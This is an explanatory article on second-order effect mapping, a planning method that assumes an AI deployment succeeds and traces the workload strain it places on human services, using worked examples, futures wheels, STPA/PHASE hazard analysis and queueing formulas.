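# Second-order effect mapping for AI deployments: finding and monitoring the human systems that a successful system strains

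## What second-order effect mapping is and why it assumes the AI system succeeds

Second-order effect mapping is a way to plan the deployment of an AI system. Planners assume the system will work exactly as its owners hope, then ask what that success will change for those around it, such as the staff who check its output, the offices that receive that output, and the trainees who used to learn on the tasks it takes over. Where the change may be more than those affected can absorb, the planners set up monitoring before launch. The method draws on sociology and healthcare improvement, and is used alongside the usual testing of AI systems, which looks for mistakes.

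Second-order effect mapping is meant to catch problems like the one in this invented example. A city pays for ramps, grab rails and other adaptations to the homes of disabled residents. Decisions on applications used to take five weeks, and many residents gave up on the forms. The city brings in an AI assistant that helps people apply and decides on eligibility within a day. An outside audit finds no wrong decisions. Each approved resident then needs a visit from an occupational therapist, employed by the local health service, who measures the doorways and specifies the work. The therapists can make 100 visits a week. They used to get 80 requests a week and now get 130, so the backlog grows by 30 a week. After six months, 780 people are waiting, which is nearly eight weeks' work. A resident who applies at that point gets a decision in a day but waits about two months for the visit. Under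 the old system, the decision took five weeks but the visit followed within days, so the same resident would have seen a therapist sooner.

Even so, the therapists now see 100 people a week instead of 80, and residents who would once have given up get their ramps.

A deployment's *headline metric*, which managers often call the "primary KPI" (key performance indicator), is the main number used to judge its success. For the city, this is the time from application to decision. A *second-order effect* is a change that follows from the system's intended result rather than from error or misuse, such as the 50 extra requests a week. A *receiving system* is a group of people, a service or an institution that gets more, less or different work because the AI system succeeds, such as the therapy service. Home visits are a *stress point* within that service, a place where the change may exceed what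 the service can absorb. *Load* is the amount of work that arrives at a stage per unit of time, and *headroom* is the capacity the stage has left after its present load. The therapists had headroom of 20 visits a week, and the assistant added 50.

Load depends on the difficulty of requests as well as their number. Suppose a visit takes two hours, so the therapists have 200 hours a week. If the assistant brought in the same number of applicants but more of them had awkward homes, and visits took two and a half hours on average, 80 visits would fill all 200 hours. A manager who counted only requests would not notice that the headroom was gone.

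The people drawing the map assume throughout that the system meets its headline metric perfectly. This is called the *success assumption*. Few systems perform that well, but the assumption stops owners from blaming every complaint from a neighbouring service on the system's mistakes and waiting for the next version. Strain that comes from success is also likely to grow, because owners tend to withdraw or repair a system that fails and extend one that works to more users. Testing for errors is still necessary, but it is done separately.

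### Errors, gamed metrics and strain from success

People may object to a deployment for very different reasons. The simplest is that the assistant might make errors, approving residents who do not qualify or turning away some who do. The remedy for this is a better model or better checking.

The metric can also be at fault. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities, gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, the government required English hospitals to see emergency patients within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How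 To Defeat It* reports Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that hospitals kept patients in ambulance queues until managers were sure of meeting the limit. Hospitals also cancelled scheduled operations during the measurement period, and put trolleys in hallways and relabelled them as beds.

AI benchmark scores also become weaker measures of ability once developers aim at them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists ways this happens: developers train on public data that contains the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' tastes.

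*Embedded Agency* repeats an existing list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the *regressional* kind, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the *extremal* kind, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where the correlation no longer holds. The *causal* kind arises when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. The *adversarial* kind arises when people with their own aims manipulate the measure, as the hospital managers did.

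*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results on what happens to a true goal G as someone selects ever harder for a high value of a measure M. The outcome depends on ξ, the discrepancy between G and M. If extreme values are more common in G than in ξ, a very high M mostly reflects a very high G, and further optimisation still helps. As extreme values of ξ become relatively more common, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, and further optimisation stops helping. Past that point the correlation turns negative, and the expected value of G falls as M rises.

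Strain from success involves another quantity, H, which is part of neither M nor G. In the city, decisions are quick, correct and useful to the residents who get them, so M and G move together and ξ is close to zero. But the wait for a therapist gets longer.

The case can partly be explained by Goodhart's law, since the city wanted ramps installed and time to decision was a poor proxy for that. Had the city measured the time from application to finished ramp, it would have noticed the queue. But the therapists also treat stroke patients, who will wait longer if the health service moves therapists' hours to clear the ramp queue, and no sensible metric for a home-adaptation programme includes stroke patients. The city could widen its goal to cover everyone the programme affects, but it would first have to find out who they are, which is the purpose of the map.

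Researchers have given gaming too much attention relative to overwork. *Incentivizing performance in health care* classifies 48 unintended consequences of performance measurement. The most common in published studies were fixation on the measure, tunnel vision, and misrepresentation or gaming, whereas the people interviewed for the paper stressed administrative work and low morale. This contrast is consistent with that imbalance, but it is only suggestive because the burdens came from measurement schemes, not AI.

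Clear real cases of strain caused by an AI system's success are hard to find, because the system usually makes errors too. Volunteers who maintain free software now receive large numbers of code contributions written by AI agents. An article from the publisher O'Reilly acknowledges that most of these are poor, but says maintainers could not keep up even if they were good. In the article, Tim Hoffman, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, explains that agents have made code easy to produce, while a few core developers still review it manually. Maintainers have not had the chance to observe what would happen if the contributions were good. In public services, too, strain from success is hard to separate from strain from error. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise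 in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Valid claims would add to the courts' workload just as invalid ones do.

### Why error testing misses strain from success

A tester who looks for errors compares a sample of outputs with the right answers and calculates the average error, R. Whether the therapists cope depends on their weekly load and their capacity, and R measures neither. If every approval is correct, R is zero whether the assistant sends out 80 a week or 130, so a perfect score can occur with no queue or with a queue of 780 people. A larger sample makes R more precise but still doesn't show whether a queue will form.

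A small pilot may not help either. If the city first tried the assistant on a twentieth of its residents, the therapists would get two or three extra requests a week, and they have room for 20. They would truthfully report no trouble, and the city would go ahead.

Safety engineers found a related limit in older methods of hazard analysis, which looked for the part of a machine that breaks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the observation that many accidents now come from unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. One component may act at the wrong moment for another, or rely on a false assumption about it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists the ways a control action can be unsafe under the method, including when it comes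 too early, too late or out of order. An approval that reaches the therapists before they can act on it resembles these timing problems, though it is milder.

Researchers on AI evaluation have reached much the same view. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) matches evaluation methods to the effects they can measure. Benchmarks, which run a model on a fixed set of tasks, measure only its immediate output. Tests in realistic settings capture more, and program evaluation, which studies whether a scheme works in practice, captures longer-term effects and broader social change. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tests centred on the model fail to capture how its outputs change outcomes over time. Both papers promote a new kind of evaluation, so they are not neutral, but their argument does not depend on benchmarks being bad, because even one that measured ability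 perfectly would provide no information about the therapists.

### From Merton to CIRCLE

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody foresaw, and pointed out that such results need not be bad. The causes Merton identified included ignorance, the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again, and the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means wanting the intended result so much that one does not consider the others. Tying a bonus to a headline metric would produce that state of mind quite reliably.

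In healthcare improvement, it is routine to ask whether a change causes harm elsewhere. A team that changes a ward or clinic should track a *balancing measure*, an indicator of such harm, alongside its headline metric. The standard example, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guidance *How to Improve*, is a hospital that shortens patients' stays and checks that readmissions do not rise. In *Measurement for Improvement*, Toulany and Shojania ask whether staff carried out an intervention properly, whether it achieved its aim, and whether it created new problems. Balancing measures address the third question.

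Practice has lagged well behind. Toma, Dreischulte and colleagues (2018), in *Balancing measures or a balanced accounting of improvement impact*, cite one review in which only 1 of 121 studies of efforts to reduce falls and catheter infections measured any unintended consequence, and another in which none of 34 studies on surgery reported on them. They also interviewed improvement experts, mostly in Scotland. One who worked in maternity care described a policy of inducing labour at 40 weeks to prevent stillbirths and newborn deaths. Women with a serious medical need for an induction could not get a place because women having elective inductions occupied all the beds. This could happen even if every induced birth went well. The example is one person's account, without figures, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

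In computing, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) coined the term "Ripple Effect Trap" for the failure to see how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposed that evaluators examine three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and its impact on the wider systems around it.

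The most developed current version is *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework that also includes a procedure for turning people's concerns into measures. It distinguishes *primary effects*, the immediate outputs of a model, from *secondary effects*, the changes those outputs cause in workflows, job roles and decisions. *Tertiary effects* build up over longer periods, for instance in productivity or in the skills people keep. The framework's running example is a classroom chatbot. A quiz it writes is a primary effect. If teachers stop reviewing the quizzes and defer to the chatbot's judgement, that is a secondary effect. A slow change in what pupils learn is a tertiary effect.

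CIRCLE sorts effects by their distance from the model, whereas second-order effect mapping sorts them by cause. If a wrong answer from the chatbot confuses a class, the confusion is a secondary effect in CIRCLE's sense, but not a second-order effect, because it results from the chatbot's failure. The teachers' loss of practice in writing quizzes is both a secondary and a second-order effect, and it would happen even if every quiz were excellent.

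### The objection that consequences cannot be predicted

The main objection to second-order effect mapping is that consequences branch without end. If each effect has four further effects, there are 1,024 of them at the fifth step. Following a single likely path doesn't help either, because five links that each hold with a probability of 70% hold together with a probability of only about 17%. A public forecast can also change the behaviour it describes, as Merton noted. A health service that hears of a coming surge may hire therapists, so that the surge does no damage and the forecast appears wrong.

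This objection seems correct when applied to any attempt to forecast the distant effects of an AI system. Second-order effect mapping has the more modest aim of producing a short list of places to watch, mostly one or two links from the system, where the multiplication has hardly begun. Places are listed largely because of facts about the present, which can be checked without a forecast. The city, for example, could have learned with one telephone call that its therapists had room for 20 more visits a week.

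Leaving a strained place off the list is also worse than including a safe one, because nobody will be watching the strained place while the queue grows, whereas the only loss from including a safe one is the effort of collecting a few unneeded numbers. This doesn't justify listing everything. IHI suggests 4 to 10 measures for a whole improvement project, including measures of success, and Toulany and Shojania warn that teams that collect extra data just in case usually run into trouble.

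A list of places to watch is harder to prove wrong than a forecast, because it is consistent with almost any outcome, including years in which nothing happens. It therefore needs a standard by which it can fail. A fair standard is that the list fails if it left out serious strain that appeared close to the system, at a place whose own staff could have named it beforehand. Strain that nobody could have named will still occur. To catch it, Toma and colleagues recommend a deliberate pause after a change goes live to look for pleasant and unpleasant surprises, and Schwartz and colleagues add exploratory signals to their monitoring.

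The team works in a fixed order. It writes down the headline metric and assumes the system fully meets it. It then maps who and what that success affects, often with a futures wheel, a diagram that arranges consequences in rings. It asks whether the people at the next stage can absorb the extra work, how people will respond when a task becomes easy, and what happens to those whose work changes. From the answers, it picks a few stress points and an indicator for each, records baselines before launch, and sets the values that will trigger action. Finally, it names the person who must act when an indicator reaches one of those values.

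## Drawing the map of who and what a success affects

A team draws the map by stating exactly what success would be and then asking several times whose work it would change. The procedure has six steps.

1. Write the success assumption as a number and a date.
2. List what would change in quantity, speed, price, difficulty, timing and who does the work.
3. For each change, name who supplies the input, who receives the output, who did the work before, and who relied on its being slow or costly.
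4. Take each group named as a new starting point and repeat, for two or three rounds in all.
5. Mark every place where an effect leads back to something already on the map.
6. Stop by a rule written down at the start.

### A small map for a planning tool

In this invented example, a district council wants to help residents who need permission to extend their homes. Residents now pay about £900 to an agent, usually a small architect's practice, and wait three weeks for drawings and forms. The council receives 20 new applications a week, accepts 12 as complete and returns the other 8. Residents correct and resubmit 5 of those but never resubmit the other 3, so 17 applications a week reach the planning officers who decide them. The council plans to offer a free AI tool that drafts the whole application from the resident's measurements and photographs. Its headline metric is the share of applications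 that are complete when first submitted, currently 60%.

The team's success assumption is that by 30 June 2028, residents use the tool for every home extension and every application is complete at first submission. "The tool makes applying easier" would be too loose to show how much work reaches whom. Under the exact version, the three applications a week that used to disappear will go through, so the officers will get 20 a week instead of 17. The council also gets about ten telephone calls a week from people who ask about an extension and never apply. If they all apply once the £900 fee is gone, the officers will get 30 applications a week. Probably fewer will apply, and the council should test that separately, but it should use a high figure to decide whom to consult.

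| What changes | Now | If the tool succeeds | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 17 complete applications a week | Up to 30 | Planning officers and everyone they consult |
| Speed | Three weeks to prepare | One evening | Residents, and builders they ask for quotes |
| Price | £900 | Nothing | Residents who could not afford an agent |
| Difficulty | Agents talk clients out of hopeless schemes | Hopeless schemes arrive, neatly drawn | Officers who must write the refusals |
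| Timing | Agents' workloads spread applications over the year | Applications bunch in spring, before the building season | Parish councils, whose volunteers comment once a month |
| Who does the work | Agents and their trainees | Residents, with the tool | Trainees who learned on house extensions |

The council can ask who supplies the input, who receives the output and who did the work before, but the answers are mostly people it already knows about, such as residents, officers and agents. Asking who relied on the work being slow or costly reveals more, because it often identifies people who have never heard of the tool. For example, the local water company's drainage engineer checks every proposed extension for sewers underneath. The agents' fee has kept that engineer's workload down for years, though the engineer may not know what agents charge.

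In the second round, the team starts from each of these people rather than the tool. If the engineer gets 30 cases a week, some replies will come late, and officers will have to wait or decide without them. If officers refuse more schemes, more residents will appeal to the national inspectorate. If more extensions get permission, builders' waiting lists will lengthen. In the third round, the team follows these effects one link further. When a resident appeals, officers must defend the refusal in writing, which leaves them less time for new applications. The team draws an arrow back to the officers and marks it as a loop.

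Each item must also be something that would still happen if every application were correct. The concern that the tool could misread a measurement doesn't meet this condition, so it goes on the list for error testing.

The council might end a branch when nobody can name an office or person to telephone, and end the whole map after three rounds, or sooner if a round adds no new name. Under this rule, the map would include "The drainage engineer gets up to 13 more cases a week," because the council could call the engineer and find out whether 13 is too many. It would leave out "The character of the district changes," which gives the council nobody to call.

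### The futures wheel

The futures wheel is the quickest way to do steps 2 to 4 when nobody yet knows who is affected. Jerome Glenn, who invented it in 1971, explains how to run one in *The Futures Wheel* (2021). It needs a large sheet of paper and a group of people.

The leader writes an event, in this case the success assumption, in an oval in the middle of the sheet. The group calls out what necessarily goes with it, and the leader writes each answer at the end of a short spoke, forming a ring. When the ring is full, the leader asks everyone to ignore the centre and name the two or three most likely consequences of each item in the ring. These form a second ring, and the group adds a third in the same way. The group then reviews the sheet and removes whatever looks unrealistic.

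Forgetting the AI tool at the centre of the map is useful because people who keep thinking about it keep producing ideas about it. Someone who starts from "the engineer has 30 cases a week" will think about drains instead.

Glenn also describes a slower version, favoured by the futurist Peter Wagschal, in which an item goes on the sheet only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps out wild speculation but seems a poor fit here. The engineer may be the only person in the room who knows how long a sewer check takes, and one doubtful colleague could keep the problem off the map. It would be better to let the person who does the work decide whether the problem belongs there.

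Glenn acknowledges several weaknesses. A careless group ends up with "intellectual spaghetti". People may mistake correlations for causes, and the wheel doesn't show clearly how likely each effect is or when it would occur. It can also produce contradictions, as when a wheel drawn for the US National Security Agency included both "more control" and "less control" among its consequences. Glenn thinks this can be a strength because it exposed a real question about how managers would react, and that seems right. If one planning officer expects colleagues to write shorter reports under pressure and another expects longer ones, both predictions should stay on the map until somebody finds out what happens.

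Glenn advises continuing until a useful picture is clear. That is too vague for a team that must defend its map later, so the procedure requires a written rule for when to stop.

### Causal loop diagrams

A wheel shows consequences spreading outwards, but some consequences feed back into their causes. In Glenn's example, more highways produce more drivers, who produce more congestion, which leads to still more highways. A *causal loop diagram* draws such a circle with a plus or minus sign on each arrow. A plus means that a change in one thing moves the next in the same direction, and a minus means that it moves the next in the opposite direction. A loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, is *reinforcing*, so a change at any point leads to further change in the same direction. A loop with an odd number is *balancing* and works against the change.

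The highway loop has three plus signs, so it is reinforcing. Officials who build a road to relieve traffic have a balancing loop in mind, in which congestion leads to more highways (plus) and highways reduce congestion (minus). Both loops can operate, and the relief may come years before the extra drivers, so the diagram should also mark which arrows are slow.

The planning map contains at least two loops. In one, more refusals lead to more appeals (plus), which leave officers less time to advise residents before they apply (minus). Less advice leads to more hopeless schemes (minus), which lead to more refusals (plus). The two minus signs cancel out, so the loop is reinforcing and a modest rise in refusals could keep growing.

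The other loop is balancing. More applications lengthen the wait for a decision, and a long wait puts some residents off applying. Applications might level off at 24 a week because residents have given up, and the council might wrongly conclude that its officers are coping.

The signs on the arrows are guesses until someone checks them, and they show only the direction of an effect. A diagram with 40 arrows is also unreadable. The technique is worth using when the same group appears in two different rings, or when a wait or a price changes how many people come forward.

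### STPA and its AI version, PHASE

System-Theoretic Process Analysis takes far more work. It suits deployments where one party directs another and a badly timed decision could hurt someone. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it for AI as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

The analyst first lists the *losses* that people want to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary within which someone has control. The analyst then draws a control diagram showing who or what gives instructions (the *controller*), what those instructions act on, and what information comes back as *feedback*. The next step is to look for *unsafe control actions*, which are instructions whose absence, content or timing would cause a hazard. Finally, the analyst identifies *loss scenarios*, the circumstances that would cause these actions.

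In the planning example, the loss is a collapsed sewer. The planning department is a controller that sends each application to the drainage engineer, allows 21 days for a reply, and treats silence as consent. Suppose the engineer can check 20 cases a week and now gets 30. After about six weeks, replies start to miss the deadline. The unsafe control action is that the department grants permission too early, before the engineer has reviewed the case, so an extension may go up over a sewer nobody has checked. The loss scenario is missing feedback, since the department can't see how many cases are waiting. Everyone has followed the rules and the tool has made no mistake. A fairly clear remedy is for the engineer to report the number of waiting cases each week and for the department to stop treating silence as consent.

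PHASE changes the original method to count losses beyond injury and damage, such as loss of privacy or creativity, and to allow a component to change roles. In one of the three case studies, a system warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The warning is advice while doctors may ignore it, but once a hospital requires them to use it, the system in effect controls them. Rismani and colleagues also add loss scenarios in which a system gains new abilities or uses faster than its safeguards change, which is a good reason to redraw a map whenever the owner extends a working system.

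Their other case studies were an automated insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Across all three they drew nine control diagrams, and repeatedly found missing feedback between teams, such as between the people who built a model and those who had collected its data. The studies show that the method can be applied to quite different kinds of AI, but they don't compare its results with those of a less laborious method. The insulin study took monthly meetings over eight months, and the storyboard study took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The lead author did the analysis each time, and Rismani and colleagues accept that an analyst's views affect the result. They suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

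The boundary needs particular care when mapping second-order effects. Rismani and colleagues illustrate it with a firm repairing a roof, which can put up safety fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. An analyst who draws the boundary where the council's control ends would leave out the engineer, who works for the water company. The method can show feedback that crosses the boundary, but only if the analyst has thought to draw it. It therefore makes sense to find the people outside the boundary with a wheel first, and keep PHASE for the two or three links where a delay would be dangerous.

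### Finding people by asking people

A team can't invite a drainage engineer it has never heard of. Teams usually solve this by *snowballing*, which means asking each person they consult to name others. The planning team might ask everyone it calls who else would get more, less or different work if the tool succeeded, and keep calling the people named until no new names come up.

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) automated this. In one version, they began with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A language model played each role and listed other groups that the system would significantly affect or that had influence over it. Software merged roles with nearly the same meaning. The model then played the new roles in the same way, until a round added nobody or the process reached a set limit. The simulated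 stakeholders, linked in a network, then proposed risks.

The test case was a companion chatbot, and the snowball reached roles such as parent and clinical pharmacist. On a five-point scale of novelty, raters gave 5 to the simulated parent's worry that over-reliance on the chatbot would hinder social life, and 1 to the product manager's worry about compatibility with existing infrastructure. More generally, risks scored higher for novelty when the researchers favoured roles that connected otherwise separate groups (3.48) than when they favoured roles with the most connections (3.18). In the planning example, the clerk of a parish council deals with residents, councillors and planning officers, so would be a good person to telephone early.

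Simulated stakeholders can't replace real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulations' output with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had produced in workshops, and only 108 had a match. They scored only the matched risks, so even those rated "novel" were risks a practitioner had thought of too. A language model can also suggest that a drainage engineer exists, but it has no information about the engineer's caseload.

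### Evidence on the quality of maps

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested brainstorming with and without an AI assistant built on GPT-4.1, in ten workshops with 54 people. Groups considered either a companion chatbot or a system for monitoring and allocating donor kidneys. Some used a futures wheel, and others used empathy mapping, which describes what one affected person sees, hears, thinks and feels. Some of the chatbot groups brainstormed freely instead, and they did clearly worse than groups that used a structured method. Five raters with legal or AI engineering backgrounds scored each idea.

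For the chatbot, groups with the assistant produced 48% more ideas and scored higher on six of eight measures of quality, all except uniqueness and novelty. The average plausibility of their risks was 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for groups without it. The gains were much smaller for kidney allocation. The risks were somewhat more specific to the system and the proposed remedies somewhat more effective, but most scores hardly changed. Govers and colleagues conclude that the assistant helps people who already know enough to build on its suggestions. They recruited participants through mailing lists and posters at universities and companies, so few probably knew much about transplants. The workshops took place in mid-2025, and a newer model might do better on a specialised subject.

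One of their less prominent observations matters more for this kind of mapping. People thought of more systemic and longer-term risks, whereas the assistant's risks mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. An assistant working alone will therefore tend to fill a map with model errors, which are ruled out by the assumption that the system succeeds. Tools that search past incidents have the same bias. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a new product to the most relevant of 2,034 recorded AI incidents. That is a useful last check, but such archives collect failures and controversies, so they would rarely include an engineer overloaded with correct applications.

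Participants mostly turned to the assistant when they had run out of ideas or time, and one admitted that people became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure. It seems best to finish a round by hand before asking the assistant what is missing, and to leave enough time to reject most of its answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a better starting list leads to a better futures wheel. They divided 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Five teams read a list of risks from the practitioners, and six read an equally long list from the simulated stakeholders. Each team then drew a wheel for a companion chatbot.

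| Average risks per team | Practitioners' list | Simulated stakeholders' list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

All the gain came in the outer rings, where people usually find it hardest to think of anything. That is encouraging, but the figures are plain averages from 11 teams, without significance tests, and a longer list is not necessarily better. The two studies are also not fully independent, because they share an author and the practitioners' risks came from the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran.

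Both studies count or rate ideas but don't test whether the predicted effects later occurred. A group could therefore score well by listing plausible risks that never happen while missing a risk that does.

### What became of past predictions

The nearest evidence on that question comes from environmental impact assessment, in which the developers of mines, roads and power stations predict a project's effects before they get permission to build. Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, compared monitoring data with the predictions that were specific enough to test. Their average accuracy was 44%, which measures how close the predicted figures came to the actual ones, not the share of predictions that came true. Accuracy was 53% where the impact turned out no worse than predicted and 33% where it turned out worse.

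*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), a British audit, covers 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could not check 377 of them, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague, or the outcome depended on timing. Of the 488 they could check, 79% were accurate or nearly so. Those 383 predictions are 44% of the total.

The same audit found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a short review from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, likewise says that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often misjudge its size. If this is also true of AI, it supports using a map as a list of places to watch rather than as a forecast.

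It may not carry over completely to AI deployments, because assessors have decades of experience with roads and quarries, while few people have any with a planning tool that works perfectly. Auditors also rely on monitoring data, which developers tend to collect for the impacts they expected, so some surprises probably went unrecorded.

Predicted benefits can be just as unreliable. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, found that three Canadian coal mines had delivered 59% of the jobs and 34% of the tax revenue that their assessments forecast. The success assumption is deliberately even more optimistic. The water company can use the figure of 30 applications a week to decide whom to telephone, but it shouldn't hire engineers based on that figure.

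The audits also suggest that a map's predictions should be specific enough to check, such as "The drainage engineer will get more than 20 cases a week by June 2028." "Pressure on consultees may increase" is too vague to be proved wrong. At Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in England, a group of local authorities has had the predictions checked twice, in the early years of building and again at its peak (*HPC Peak Construction Impacts Study*, 2024). A council that keeps its dated map could do the same for an AI tool at much lower cost.

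### Common errors

The most common error is probably to invite only the people who will use the system, which in the planning example means residents and perhaps planning officers. The residents will be delighted, the officers will talk about their own caseload, and nobody will mention sewers. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found that AI governance similarly relies on a small set of experts. In the study, laypeople read short stories about the harms of AI in the news media and suggested who should do what about them, and a second group then ranked the suggestions. The council could likewise send a one-page story about an ordinary week in June 2028 to parish clerks, builders and the water company, and ask each what their own week would look like.

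A map may also stop at the organisation's edge, sometimes because of the instructions given to the people drawing it. In workshops to design their assistant, Govers and colleagues asked participants to take the developers' point of view and name risks that a development team could realistically address. That makes sense for improving a product, but it would exclude the drainage engineer, whose workload no developer can fix. A problem should go on the map before anyone asks who could solve it. A quick check is to count how many of the listed groups work for someone other than the system's owner. If none do, the map is almost certainly unfinished.

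The opposite failure is a list too long to use. A wheel with six items in the first ring and three spokes from each item after that has 6 + 18 + 54 = 78 entries by the third ring. Deleting the dull entries risks losing real strains, which are often dull. Regrouping the entries by receiving system is safer, so that "late replies", "skimmed drawings" and "extensions over sewers" all go under the drainage engineer. The planning map then has six receiving systems: the planning officers, the drainage engineer, the parish councils, the appeals inspectorate, the builders, and the agents with their trainees. Each gets one line for what would change, by roughly how much, and whom to phone.

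## Testing whether the next human stage can absorb the extra work

The phone call to each receiving system should produce three numbers: how much work arrives in an ordinary week, how much the staff could finish if they were never idle, and how long a case can wait before the delay harms someone. If the load under the success assumption is above capacity, the difference is the weekly growth of the backlog, as it was for the therapists. Loads slightly below capacity need more care, because waits become long well before the load reaches capacity.

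### Waits just below capacity

Suppose a reviewer can finish 100 items a day on average. Items arrive at random, so many come in some hours and none in others. The reviewer can't use a quiet Monday to check items that arrive on Tuesday, so queues form even when fewer than 100 items arrive a day on average.

In the simplest model, arrivals are independent of each other, checking times vary widely around their average (they follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and the reviewer takes items in order. Write λ (lambda) for the load and μ (mu) for the capacity, both in items a day, and W for the mean time from an item's arrival to its completion. A new item finds L others there on average. Each of them takes 1/μ of a day, and so does the new item, so W = (L + 1)/μ. The average number present is also the arrival rate times the time each item stays, so L = λW. Substituting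 λW for L gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The mean time is one divided by the headroom. At a load of 80 it is 1/20 of a day, or 24 minutes in an eight-hour day. At 95 it is 1/5 of a day, or 96 minutes, so a 19% rise in load makes the time four times as long. At 99 it is a whole day. At 100 or above there is no stable average, because the backlog grows without limit. With 105 arrivals a day, about 100 items are waiting after 20 days.

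Where there is a deadline, the same model gives the share of items that take longer than a time limit t, which is e^(−(μ − λ)t), where e is about 2.718. The drainage engineer in the planning example can check 20 cases a week, and the council treats three weeks' silence as consent. At the old load of 17 cases a week, almost none would miss the deadline. At 19, the mean time is one week and 5% are late. At 19.5, the mean is two weeks and 22% are late. The engineer can therefore safely take only one or two more cases a week, although there appears to be room for three.

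These are long-run averages. When the load jumps from 80 to 95, the queue takes several weeks to approach its new length, so a trial of a few days will show a shorter queue than the stage will eventually have.

### Less work but longer waits

A team might expect waits to shrink if AI reduces the average time a person spends on each task. That is often true, but not always, because waits also depend on how much task times vary. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result for queues with one server and random arrivals, takes this into account:

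mean wait = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

The wait here is the time before anyone starts the task. S is the time one task takes, and E means "the average of", so E[S] is the mean task time and E[S²] is the mean of the squared task times. ρ (rho) is utilisation, which equals λ × E[S].

Suppose 0.08 tasks arrive each minute, or 4.8 an hour, and every task takes exactly 10 minutes. Then ρ is 0.8, E[S²] is 100, and the mean wait is 0.08 × 100 / (2 × 0.2) = 20 minutes.

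Now an AI system drafts the answers. A person can check 90% of them in 4 minutes each, but the other 10% take 44 minutes each. The mean review time falls to 8 minutes and utilisation to 0.64. However, E[S²] rises to 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 1,936 = 208, so the mean wait rises to 0.08 × 208 / (2 × 0.36), or about 23 minutes, even though the reviewer has less work.

This happens because a new task is more likely to arrive during a long task than a short one. The 44-minute tasks are a tenth of the total but take up 55% of the reviewer's working time. When a new task arrives while the reviewer is busy, the current task therefore has an average of 13 minutes left, compared with 5 minutes when every task took 10.

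In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use the term *variance wedge* for cases where AI reduces the mean human time per task but lengthens the mean wait. In their model, the AI's draft takes no human time, and a reviewer spends r hours checking it. With probability p, an error gets past the reviewer and the task comes back as rework, which takes m hours on average. The mean human time per task is then r + pm. AI saves work only if this is less than the time the task takes by hand.

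In their illustrative example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation, while checking an AI draft takes half an hour. But 15% of the AI drafts come back and need about 2 hours 20 minutes more on average, which raises the mean time per task with AI to 51 minutes. At these figures, AI lengthens the wait if fewer than 0.76 tasks arrive per hour and shortens it if more do.

AI helps at high loads because a busy team gains most from any saving in average time. The example of the 10-minute tasks shows the same reversal:

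| Tasks an hour | Mean wait, every task 10 minutes | Mean wait, 90% take 4 minutes and 10% take 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3.6 | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 4.8 | 20 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 5.4 | 45 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 6.6 | Grows without limit | 95 minutes |

Bartolucci and Vivo turn this into a test that a team can apply before launch. AI shortens the wait if

(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H)

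where A stands for work with AI and H for work by hand, τ (tau) is the mean human time per task, and c² is the variance of that time divided by the square of its mean. In the example at 4.8 tasks an hour, the left side is 3.25 and the right side is 1.5625 × 1.8 = 2.81, so the test fails and the wait grows.

The formula applies whatever the reason some tasks take 44 minutes. Rework is a difficult reason for second-order effect mapping to use, because it comes from the AI's errors and the map assumes there are none. But the 44-minute tasks might instead be good drafts on hard subjects, which take a long time to check.

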